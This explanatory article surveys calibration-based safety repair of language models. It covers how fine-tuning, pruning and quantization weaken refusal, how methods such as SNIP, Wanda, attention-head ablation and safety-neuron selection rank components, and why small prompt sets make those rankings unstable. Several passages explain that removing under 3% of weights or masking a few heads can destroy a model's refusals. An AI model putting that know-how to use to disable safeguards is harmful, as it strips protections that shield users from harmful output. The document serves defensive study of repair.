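# Sample size and ranking instability in calibration-based safety repair of language models

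## Repairing a model's safety from a small set of example prompts

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training. They train the model first on large amounts of ordinary text and then, more briefly, on examples and feedback that teach it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Later changes to the model can undo part of that second stage. Calibration-based safety repair is a group of methods for restoring safe behaviour with little computation. An engineer runs a small set of example prompts through the model, uses them to estimate which internal parts matter most for safe behaviour, and repairs or protects only those parts. The set often holds no more than one or two hundred prompts, so a different set of the same size might identify different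 parts.

### What safety training gives a model, and how the model loses it

Language models are trained to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. *HyperSafe* (2026), a paper on restoring lost refusals, lists the usual ways of teaching it: training the model on curated demonstrations, rewarding it for answers that people prefer, having it follow a written set of principles, and training it directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

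Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text to suit a model to a particular job, often weakens refusal even when the text is harmless. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data and compared their refusal rates before and after, averaged over seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refused less. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while a general collection of instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and by 64.5 in another, from 78% to under 14%, so the subject of the training data was a poor guide to how far refusal would fall. Adding a few harmful examples to the training data weakens safety further. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024),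 in *NLSR*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task. The model gave unsafe answers to 34.2% of harmful queries when 1% of those examples were harmful, and to 73.8% when 30% were.

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights from six models that read both images and text. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts that get a harmful answer, rose in all six by roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. They attribute the rise to pruning methods keeping the weights that matter for ordinary tasks, since some of the weights behind refusal contribute little to those tasks. In one example, given a prompt about how to set up a fake investment to scam people, the original model refused, while the pruned model said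 that fraud is illegal and then began listing the steps.

Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that they can be stored in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured an attack success rate of 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat before quantization. After three different 4-bit methods, all supplied with harmless data, the rate was 16.9%, 18.5% and 42.3%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the loss of safety. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found a similar pattern when they left the weights alone and quantized only the cache of intermediate values that a model keeps while it writes. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts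 ordinary text, rose by 3%.

That 15.2% is a refusal flip rate, the share of prompts the original model refused that the altered model answers:

$$\text{refusal flip rate} = \frac{\text{prompts the original refused and the altered model answers}}{\text{prompts the original refused}}$$

The flip rate is calculated only over prompts the original model refused, while the attack success rate covers every test prompt, including those the original model already answered. The flip rate therefore isolates the effect of the change. It can also rest on very few events. Xu and colleagues report a rate of 0.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is about 4 flips among 484 refusals.

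Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers judge success differently. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked the usual phrases of refusal, whereas Li, Yi and colleagues had a second model judge whether each answer was safe. A model that refused every prompt would score as safe on both measures. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a model with a 2-bit cache refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and also answered more than half of the unsafe prompts it used to refuse. Studies of repair therefore usually report utility, the model's ability on ordinary, harmless tasks, alongside safety.

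### The repair chain

This kind of repair starts by using example prompts to give each component of the model an importance score, which estimates how much the component contributes to safe behaviour. A component is any unit the method ranks, from a single weight to a whole layer. The method then ranks the components by score, acts on those above a cutoff, and tests the model's safety.

Li, Yi and colleagues repair pruned models using two sets of examples. One pairs harmful images and instructions with refusals, and the other pairs harmless ones with ordinary answers. To score the model's attention heads, the units inside each layer that relate parts of the input to one another, they suppress one head at a time and measure how much the model's output on the harmful examples changes. They select the few heads that change it most. Within those heads, they score each weight for safety on the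 harmful set and for utility on the harmless set. They then restore the pruned weights that rank high for safety and not too low for utility. Finally, they test the repaired model on two collections of about 500 harmful prompts each, none of which they used in the scoring.

Pruning raised the attack success rate of one model, Qwen2-VL, from 6.8% to 22.2%. The repair lowered it to 16.8%, recovering a little over a third of the lost safety, and restored fewer than two weights for every million pruned. On another model, moving the cutoff from the top 35% of safety scores to the top 50% restored more weights but raised the attack success rate from 14.6% to 16.0%.

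Other methods follow the same sequence but do something different to the selected weights. Yi and colleagues replace them with weights from a reference copy whose safety training they have deliberately exaggerated. Chen and colleagues retrain them, or in one variant leave them at 16 bits while quantizing the rest. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes its own repair and surveys several others, including further pruning and a very brief round of extra fine-tuning. Some methods freeze the selected weights before fine-tuning so that it cannot alter them.

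A good ranking of safety weights does not guarantee a good repair. Wei and colleagues located weights whose removal pushed the attack success rate close to 100%, so their scores had clearly identified weights that matter for safety. Yet after they fine-tuned the model on 50 harmless examples, the rate reached 91% whether they had frozen no weights or the top-ranked safety weights, up to 48% of the model. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old safety mechanism.

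### Why repair only a few components

Cost is the plainer reason. Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that their repair could update in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| none | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

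Updating the top 60% produced nearly all the safety benefit in a little over half the computing time. In pruned and quantized models, every weight restored or kept at full precision also loses some of the savings from compression.

The other reason is to protect utility, though the table does not support it, since the model scored best on MT-Bench when every weight was open to change. Wei and colleagues point out that a model must understand a request for five steps to commit a fraud before it can refuse, so safety depends on general ability. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores, average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. When they spared the weights that also ranked high for utility, they could destroy the model's safety by removing under 3% of its weights, with accuracy still above 0.5. One can reasonably infer from these removal experiments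 that a repair should be equally selective. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, add that a few individual weights have an outsized influence on everything a model does, and that a broad edit risks disturbing them. They confine their edit to the part of each weight matrix most active on harmful prompts.

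Few studies directly compare narrow and broad repair. Li, Yi and colleagues did so by restoring whole attention heads instead of selected weights. On Qwen2.5-VL, the broad repair restored about 650 times as many weights as the narrow one. The attack success rate was 9.4% after the broad repair and 9.0% after the narrow repair, a difference of two prompts on a 500-prompt test.

Seth and colleagues order repair methods by how much of the model they change, from the whole model down to single circuits. They observe that the more targeted an edit is, the more it depends on correctly locating the parts of the model responsible for safety. A method that restores only two weights in a million therefore needs a very good ranking of the weights, while one that adjusts every weight needs no ranking.

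### What a calibration set contains, and how large it is

The examples that produce the ranking make up the calibration set. The term is also used in pruning and quantization, for the sample of data on which a method measures the model before compressing it. In machine learning, "calibration" more often has an unrelated meaning to do with confidence, where a model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

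Wei and colleagues set a pattern that later work has followed. To build their safety set, they took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list, held back 100 for testing, gave the other 420 to Llama2-7B-chat and collected its refusals. One version of the set keeps each refusal in full, and another keeps only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". Their utility set holds ordinary instructions and answers, with anything related to safety filtered out. An engineer can use the two sets to separate components that matter for refusing from components that matter for everything the model does.

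The sets of example prompts are small. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes used in four existing approaches, which appear below with those of two other methods.

| Method | Calibration examples | What the method selects from |
|---|---|---|
| Layer scan of Xu and colleagues | at least 50, then 20 to choose the type of remedy | a few dozen layers (28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 48 in Yi-1.5-9B) |
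| SafeLayer | 100, then 731 | runs of neighbouring layers |
| Head and weight repair of Li, Yi and colleagues | 100 or 128 for the weight scores | 784 to 1,280 attention heads, then single weights |
| Weight scores of Wei and colleagues | 128 | single weights, in models with 7 or 13 billion |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | rows and columns of weight matrices |
| Transplant method of Yi and colleagues | 2,000 | weights of a small trained add-on to the model |

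The number of example prompts does not scale with the number of components to rank. A scan of 28 layers uses at least 50 prompts, while a ranking of 7 billion weights uses 128. Each prompt yields a score for every weight, so each weight's final score draws on all 128 prompts, but the method then has to rank billions of these estimates.

### Another draw, or another kind of prompt

Suppose an engineer draws 128 harmful prompts at random from a large collection, uses them to rank a model's components, and repairs the top-ranked ones. A colleague does the same with another 128 prompts from that collection. Their scores will differ a little because they are averages over different samples, so components near the cutoff may fall on different sides of it. The two engineers would then repair different sets of components.

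Published work rarely checks whether a different sample of prompts would change the result. According to Li, Su and colleagues, three of the methods they examined had relied on a single dataset, and Wei and colleagues had sampled repeatedly without checking whether the results agreed. Li, Yi and colleagues drew their examples at random but report fixed random seeds, so they give no estimate of how much another draw would have changed their results. Li, Su and colleagues compared the components selected using ten datasets and found mostly low to moderate overlap. They did not repair a model from each set of components to see whether its safety also differed.

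A larger sample should make the scores more stable, but it won't correct for unrepresentative prompts. If every example is a blunt request for something criminal, 10,000 of them may produce a very stable ranking of the components that matter for refusing blunt requests. That ranking may not show which components matter when a request is disguised or concerns a harm absent from the sample. The usual safety test can miss this gap because its prompts often come from the same source as the calibration set, as the two parts of AdvBench do.

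Seth and colleagues found that a safety repair worked much better on some kinds of prompt than on others. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, and a repair raised it to 93.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, the rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the same repair raised it only to 4.2%. They did not vary the examples used for the repair, so we can't tell from this study whether lending prompts would have produced a better one. The results do show that a repair can look complete on general requests and still fall short on the ones the model was most likely to receive in its job.

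## How calibration prompts become a ranking, and the ranking a repair

To rank a model's components, an engineer gives each one a score based on the model's behaviour on the calibration prompts. There are several scoring rules, and the effect of the number of prompts, n, depends on the rule. Some rules average a quantity over the prompts, so a larger n makes the scores more precise. At least one rule keeps only the components that pass a test on every prompt, so a larger n makes the rule stricter and can shrink the set of components it keeps.

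### Scoring single weights: SNIP and Wanda

The approach goes back to Wei and colleagues, who took two scores from pruning research. Developers use the lowest scores to find weights they can remove. Wei and colleagues computed the same scores on harmful prompts paired with refusals and used the highest to find the weights that refusal depends on.

The first score, SNIP, estimates how much the model's loss would change if a weight were set to zero. The loss on a calibration pair x is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the refusal after reading the prompt, so it is low when the model finds the refusal likely. For a weight $W_{ij}$ and n pairs, the score is

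$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left| W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_k)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The estimate assumes that no other weight is removed. Scoring every weight on one pair takes one forward and one backward pass.

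Here n is the number of terms in an average. If the pairs are independent random draws and a weight's score has standard deviation σ across pairs, its average has standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 128 pairs to 512 would halve the standard error.

The absolute value inside the sum stops a weight's effects on different prompts from cancelling, but it also discards their direction. A high SNIP score therefore indicates that a weight influences refusals, but not whether it makes them more or less likely, and increasing n does not change this.

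The second score, Wanda, needs no gradient:

$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

$X_j$ lists the activations (the values that reach input j of the layer) at every token of the calibration responses, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wei and colleagues leave out the prompt tokens. A weight scores high if it is large and its input is strongly active while the model refuses. Wanda approximates the change in the layer's own output but doesn't measure whether the refusal depends on that change.

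More calibration text makes every norm larger, but the ranking depends only on how active the inputs are relative to one another. Those proportions stabilize as more text is added. Longer responses have more influence because they contribute more tokens.

The choice of prompts can change Wanda's scores in fewer ways than SNIP's. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Wanda estimates 4,096 norms from the calibration data and uses the sizes of the 16.8 million weights as they are, while SNIP estimates a separate average for each weight. This may partly explain why Li, Su and colleagues found that Wanda's selections agreed better across datasets than SNIP's.

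Wei and colleagues drew their 128 safety pairs from a pool of 7,220, which covered only 420 harmful instructions, with about 17 refusals each. If the refusals were spread evenly, a random draw of 128 pairs would cover about 110 different instructions, so the effective sample was probably a little smaller than 128. They got similar results from full refusals and from the opening phrases alone. They repeated one group of experiments, in which they removed the lowest-scoring weights, with three random seeds. They did not vary the number of pairs.

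### Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones

A component can be very active during refusals simply because it is active all the time. Activation contrast deals with this by comparing a component's activation on harmful prompts with its activation on harmless ones. In the simplest version the score is the difference between two averages:

$$d_c = \left|\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{x\in \text{harmful}} a_c(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{x\in \text{harmless}} a_c(x)\right|$$

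The variance of the difference is $\sigma_h^2/n_h + \sigma_b^2/n_b$, where $n_h$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, but a very large harmless set can't make up for a small harmful one, because it doesn't reduce the first term.

Wei and colleagues tested a related score on attention heads. They ran 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions through Llama2-7B-chat, trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell the two apart, and ranked the 1,024 heads by accuracy on held-out instructions. More than half the heads scored above 95%. The 5-to-2 split left about 240 instructions for this test, so an accuracy above 95% means between 229 and 240 correct answers. More than 500 heads therefore shared twelve possible scores, and the order among the best of them must have depended heavily on ties and on single prompts.

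The ranking also worked poorly. Removing the top-ranked heads damaged safety less than removing weights chosen by SNIP with a correction for utility, at every level of remaining accuracy on ordinary tasks. A head can carry information about whether a request is harmful even if the refusal doesn't depend on that head.

Another method contrasts two models instead of two kinds of prompt. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looks for neurons whose activations differ between a safety-trained model and one without that training. This requires a model that is already safe, but an engineer repairing a fine-tuned or compressed model can often use the original.

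### Removing a component and measuring the change

Ablation is more direct. The engineer switches a component off, runs the prompt again and measures how far the result moves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, do this for neurons, by which they mean single rows or columns of a weight matrix. (Wei and colleagues use the same word for single weights.) Their score for a neuron N on a prompt x is

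$$s(N,x)=\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x)-h(x)\rVert_2$$

where $h(x)$ is the output of the neuron's layer and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the output with the neuron at zero. The score needs only the prompt, while SNIP also needs a refusal to go with it.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, score attention heads by the change in the model's prediction of the next token. They call the result the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships:

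$$\text{Ships}(x,h)=\sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token v, and $q_v$ is the probability it gives with head h masked. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if masking the head changes nothing. Like SNIP, it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Zhou and colleagues argue that this matters little because a safety-trained model's refusals are so uniform that almost any departure from them is a step towards answering. Their own results limit this argument. When they removed heads in groups, the attack success rate peaked at around three heads and then fell because the model had begun to write nonsense.

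Masking the top-ranked attention head for each query, about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.04 to 0.64. Masking can either flatten a head's attention, so that it weighs all earlier tokens equally, or shrink its output almost to nothing. On Llama-2-7b-chat, these two methods produced top-ten lists with hardly any heads in common, so a ranking of heads can change almost completely while the prompts stay the same.

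For a whole set of prompts, Zhou and colleagues don't average the scores from each prompt. They stack the model's final-layer activations into a matrix with one row per harmful prompt, and use singular value decomposition to extract its main patterns. They then mask a head, extract the patterns again and add up the angles between the old patterns and the new:

$$\text{Ships}(Q,h)=\sum_{r}\phi_r$$

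where Q is the set of prompts and $\phi_r$ is the r-th angle. Each pattern has one entry for every prompt, so an extra prompt alters the geometry for all the heads at once instead of adding one term to a sum. The simple $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ formula no longer applies, and anyone who wants to know how noisy the scores are would have to redraw the prompts and recompute them.

Ablation also takes more computation, since it needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. For 1,024 heads and 100 prompts, that is 102,400 runs, compared with 100 forward and backward passes for SNIP. Zhou and colleagues do not generate full answers, which they estimate cuts the computation from about 850 GPU hours to 6. Zhao and colleagues compute the effects of many neurons in parallel, with an approximation for the attention layers. The computation still grows in proportion to n, which is a practical reason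 to keep the calibration set small.

### Averages and unanimous votes

Zhao and colleagues combine their prompts by a much stricter rule than averaging. They call a neuron active on a prompt if its score reaches a threshold ε, and they select only the neurons that are active on every harmful prompt in the set X:

$$N_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{x\in X}\{N : s(N,x)\ge\varepsilon\}$$

Li, Su and colleagues report that the published code checks whether a neuron ranks among the top 1,000 or 2,000 in its matrix, depending on the matrix type. Under either test, adding a prompt can remove neurons from the selected set but never add any.

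The effect is large. If a neuron is active on a proportion p of all possible harmful prompts, it passes n independent draws with probability $p^n$:

| Share of prompts on which the neuron is active | Chance of selection, 10 prompts | 50 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

A neuron that is active on 99% of harmful prompts would probably be selected with 50 prompts and probably be excluded with 200, the number Li, Su and colleagues list for this method. The size of the calibration set is therefore a hidden setting for how strict the selection is. Two engineers who use different numbers of prompts will repair different amounts of the model, even if both samples are perfectly representative. A single odd prompt, such as one that is in another language or isn't harmful, can also rule out neurons that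 are active on the other 199. A rule that required activity on 95% of the prompts would behave like an average again, because the share of prompts on which a neuron is active converges to a fixed number as the sample grows.

Strictness may still be useful for finding components that matter everywhere. *Who Transfers Safety?* applies a similar idea to languages, keeping only the safety neurons that widely used languages share with less widely used ones. Suppressing these neurons weakened safety in several of the less widely used languages at once.

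The neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected matter for refusal. When they switched off about 0.5% of neurons in Llama2-7B-Chat, the average attack success rate on three tests rose from 4.2% to 87.2%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 6.0%. This comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of damaging the model. They also retrained only the selected neurons on 50 examples of refusal, which lowered the average attack success rate of Llama3-8B-Instruction from 65.5% to 2.0%. When they varied the number of training examples, they found that about 40 gave most of the benefit. That experiment varied the retraining data but not the prompts used to select the neurons, so it doesn't show how many prompts the selection needs.

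### The cut, and components that do two jobs

The engineer uses a cutoff to turn the scores into a set of selected weights. Wei and colleagues apply the cutoff separately to each row of each weight matrix, selecting the top q% of the row by safety score. In a row of 4,096 weights, q = 5 selects 205. The same percentage is selected from every row, whether or not the row has much to do with safety, and the 205th-ranked weight is selected while the 206th is not, however small the difference between their scores.

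To leave out the weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, Wei and colleagues score every weight a second time on their utility set, take the top p% in each row, and subtract them from the safety selection:

$$S(p,q)=S^{s}(q)-S^{u}(p)$$

$S^s(q)$ is the top q% of weights ranked by safety, and $S^u(p)$ is the top p% ranked by utility. Removing $S^u(p)$ from $S^s(q)$ leaves the weights that rank high for refusals but not for utility. Among the tested values of p and q, which ranged from 0.1% to 90%, the best combinations were around 5% for both.

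Later work keeps the subtraction. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) selects the neurons that score highest on harmful queries and reports that adjusting all of them significantly degrades the model, so it excludes those that serve basic understanding. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, still use Wanda scores with the same subtraction.

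Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that it helps in a repair. They found the neurons that matter for ordinary text by running their method on Wikipedia, and strengthened only the safety neurons outside that group. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which weakens refusal:

| Model | Attack success rate before fine-tuning | After, no protection | After, all safety neurons strengthened first | After, only non-shared safety neurons strengthened first |
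|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

Leaving out the shared neurons gave clearly better protection in both models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining loss in Llama2 to a shortage of safety neurons that aren't shared.

Subtraction makes the selected set less stable, though, because the set now depends on two samples and two cuts. A weight can enter or leave the set when its safety score crosses one cut or its utility score crosses the other. Safety and utility scores also tend to rise together, so subtraction probably removes many of the weights with the highest safety scores. The remaining weights would then lie closer to the safety cut, where small errors matter most. This would fit the finding of Li, Su and colleagues that selected sets agree less across datasets after subtraction.

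### Q-resafe: retraining the selected weights of a quantized model

Chen and colleagues use the SNIP score in Q-resafe, their method for repairing quantized models. They first give each calibration prompt to both the original model and its quantized copy. They label the original's response as better and the copy's as worse, so no person has to judge the responses.

They then compute SNIP scores for the quantized model's weights and select the top share τ, normally 60%. A mask M records the selection, with 1 for each selected weight and 0 for the rest. The repair adds a correction to the quantized weights $Q_0$:

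$$Q = Q_0 + \text{Quant}(M\odot AB)$$

A and B are two smaller matrices whose product is the correction, a common way to reduce the resources needed for training. The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the correction entry by entry, and Quant rounds the result to the same low precision as the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues train A and B by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of each better response relative to the worse one, measured against the unrepaired copy. In the step-by-step version of the algorithm, they apply masks to A and B instead of to their product. Each entry of the product depends on a whole row of A and a whole column of B, so the correction may change some weights outside the selected set.

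The scores go out of date as training changes the model, so Chen and colleagues recompute them and redraw the mask every 1,000 steps. This keeps the ranking up to date with the weights, but it doesn't reduce the error from a small or unusual calibration set, because the new scores come from the same prompts.

The results are good. In 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Q-resafe was as safe as the same training applied without a mask, and quicker:

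| Quantization method | Repair | Attack success rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | preference training, no mask | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| LLM-QAT | Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| QLoRA | preference training, no mask | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| QLoRA | Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.2 |

It is less clear how much of this is due to the ranking. With 60% of the weights open to change, even a poor ranking would include many of the useful ones. Chen and colleagues test different values of τ but don't compare the top 60% with a random 60%, so their study lacks the control that Zhao and colleagues ran. Some of Chen and colleagues' calibration data is harmless conversation. SNIP scores from such data measure which weights matter for ordinary replies, and there is no obvious reason those should be the weights behind refusal.

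The variant that keeps the top-scoring weights at 16 bits and quantizes the others to 4 tests the selection more directly, because it involves no retraining. Under one sampling setting, the original Llama model had an attack success rate of 25.1%, ordinary 4-bit quantization raised it to 42.4%, and the variant brought it back to 25.0%. If the usual 60% cutoff also applied here, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose much of the benefit of compression.

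The size of the calibration set is unclear. For their survey of quantization methods, Chen and colleagues describe sets of 10 random examples. For the test of different cutoffs, they name UltraChat_200k, a large collection of harmless conversations, in one place and Alpaca-cleaned in another. They varied the number of examples in one experiment, which used deliberately harmful data. With 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama model ended at 13.5%, 13.9% and 14.1% after Q-resafe, while the QLoRA version without it went from 85.3% to 95.7%. The repair therefore held up as the amount of harmful data increased, but Chen and colleagues did not test how the selected weights would change with another sample of the same size.

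### Hierarchical Safety Realignment: restoring pruned weights

Hierarchical Safety Realignment, by Li, Yi and colleagues, repairs pruned vision-language models in two stages. It first ranks the heads by their dataset-level Ships score and keeps the top few, for example four. It then ranks the weights inside those heads using SNIP, Wanda or the related SparseGPT pruning score. The second stage can't correct an error in the first ranking, because it considers only weights in the selected heads.

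Their selection rule looks like that of Wei and colleagues but has an extra condition:

$$S=\big(S^{s}(q)\cap S^{u}(p_{\max})\big)-S^{u}(p)$$

$S^u(p)$ is the set of weights that pruning kept because of their high utility. Subtracting it leaves the weights that pruning deleted. Of these, the method restores those that rank in the top q% for safety and fall within a looser utility limit, $p_{\max}$. This limit is meant to avoid restoring weights that would harm the model's ordinary abilities. Whether a weight is restored therefore depends on three cutoffs, $p$, $q$ and $p_{\max}$, in addition to the cutoff used to select its head.

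The benefit varied widely. With half the weights pruned by Wanda, the repair recovered the following shares of the lost safety, averaged over two tests:

| Model | Original attack success rate | After pruning | After repair | Lost safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
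| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |

The percentages in the last column are easy to misread where pruning did little harm. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral lost only 2.9 points, so its full recovery is a smaller change than Qwen2.5-VL's partial recovery. Two text-only models also improved, from 6% to 4% and from 23% to 19%, but on a 100-prompt test those are differences of two and four answers.

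The outcome also varied with the number of heads repaired. On LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, Li, Yi and colleagues repaired between 8 and 20 heads, and attack success rates ranged from 15.6% to 16.6% with no steady trend. That one-point range is about a third of the safety the model had lost. They suggest that some heads contain many useful weights and others few. Since the repair restores weights one head at a time, a small change in the order of the heads could plausibly have a similar effect, though they did not test this.

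Li, Yi and colleagues drew the 128 examples in each calibration set from pools of 1,023 harmful and 977 harmless image-instruction pairs. For Llama3.2-Vision, they used only 100 because of limited computing power. They set the random seed to 0 for most models and to 727 for the two Qwen models, and give no reason for the difference. They varied the cutoffs, the share of weights pruned and the pruning method, but not the number of calibration examples.

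## Why small calibration sets reorder components, and how to measure it

A component's importance score on a calibration set estimates the score it would have over all prompts of the same kind. When the errors in these estimates are larger than the gaps between components' true scores, the ranking depends partly on which prompts the engineer used. If the scores are averages, the engineer can calculate how often this will happen.

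### How often two components swap places

Take two components, A and B, and let A's true mean score be higher by Δ. On each calibration prompt, subtract B's score from A's. These differences have mean Δ and some standard deviation s. The engineer ranks components by their average scores, so B comes out ahead whenever the average of the n differences is negative. If the prompts are independent random draws, that average has standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$ and, unless n is very small, roughly follows a bell curve centred on Δ. The chance of the wrong order is therefore

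$$P(\text{B ranks above A}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Gap relative to variation, Δ/s | 20 prompts | 128 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 41% | 29% | 13% |

For the smaller gap, reducing the chance of a wrong order to 1% would take about 2,160 prompts. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap a quarter of the size needs sixteen times as many. Two engineers with separate calibration sets will disagree about a pair whenever exactly one of them has it in the wrong order. If each has 128 prompts and Δ/s is 0.05, they will disagree 41% of the time.

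Few repair studies report how much a component's score varies from prompt to prompt, but researchers have measured it in circuit discovery, a neighbouring field that looks for the connections inside a model that carry out a particular task. Circuit discovery also scores parts of a model on example prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, scored the connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on simple language tasks. When they measured each connection's effect directly, by altering its signal and rerunning the model, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used a faster estimate based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

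Suppose two components have mean scores that differ by 10%, and their scores vary independently across prompts. A sample of 128 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 5% of the time if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 21% of the time if it equals the mean. SNIP also relies on gradients, so its scores may be similarly noisy, but Méloux and colleagues did not test SNIP or any safety task.

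The formula also works for scores that are simple counts. An engineer might score each layer by the refusal flip rate when that layer alone is altered. Say that one layer's true rate is 25% and another's is 20%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so if the two layers' flips are independent,

$$s=\sqrt{0.25\times0.75+0.20\times0.80}\approx 0.59$$

and Δ/s is about 0.085. The wrong layer leads about 35% of the time with 20 prompts, 25% with 63 and 3% with 520. With 20 prompts, the expected result is five flips against four, so the whole difference between the layers comes down to one prompt. The layers also tie in about 14% of such draws, and the 35% counts half of those ties as errors.

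Independence is a pessimistic assumption here because the engineer tests both layers on the same prompts, and a prompt that the model barely refuses may flip no matter which layer is altered. When the two layers' scores rise and fall together, part of the variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and s shrinks. If the correlation between the two layers' flips were 0.5, the chance of a wrong order would be 30% with 20 prompts and 17% with 63. Scoring every component on the same prompts is therefore better than using a separate sample for each.

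### Errors gather at the cut

Most swaps in rank make no difference to a repair. If the method restores the top 50 attention heads and treats them all alike, it doesn't matter whether a head ranks 3rd or 12th. The selected set changes only when a component crosses the cut between 50th and 51st place. The chance of landing on the wrong side is close to 50% for a component whose true score is almost exactly at the cut, and about 2% or less for one more than two standard errors away. Nearly all the errors therefore come from a narrow band of scores around the cut, and their number depends on how many components have scores in that band.

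Suppose the true scores are normally distributed and the standard error of each estimate is a fifth of the true scores' standard deviation. If two engineers each select the top 5% of components using separate calibration sets, about 23% of the components in either selection will be missing from the other. With four times as many prompts, the standard error halves and the figure falls to about 12%.

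*Modeling the variability of rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) analyses why the extreme top of a ranking is often reliable when the rest is not. Extreme scores tend to be spaced out, so the gaps between them can exceed the noise, while scores lower down are bunched together. If the true scores have a thin-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the number of leading items whose exact ranks can be trusted grows only as about the fourth root of the sample size, so doubling that number takes roughly sixteen times as much data. More ranks are reliable when the tail is heavy, meaning a few items score far above the rest.

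Like a calibration problem, one of their examples has few samples and many items to rank. It uses 62 tissue samples to rank 2,000 genes by how strongly they distinguish tumours from normal tissue. The 90% prediction intervals for a gene's rank spanned 1,400 places on average. The top four genes had much more stable ranks than the others, although even their exact order was uncertain.

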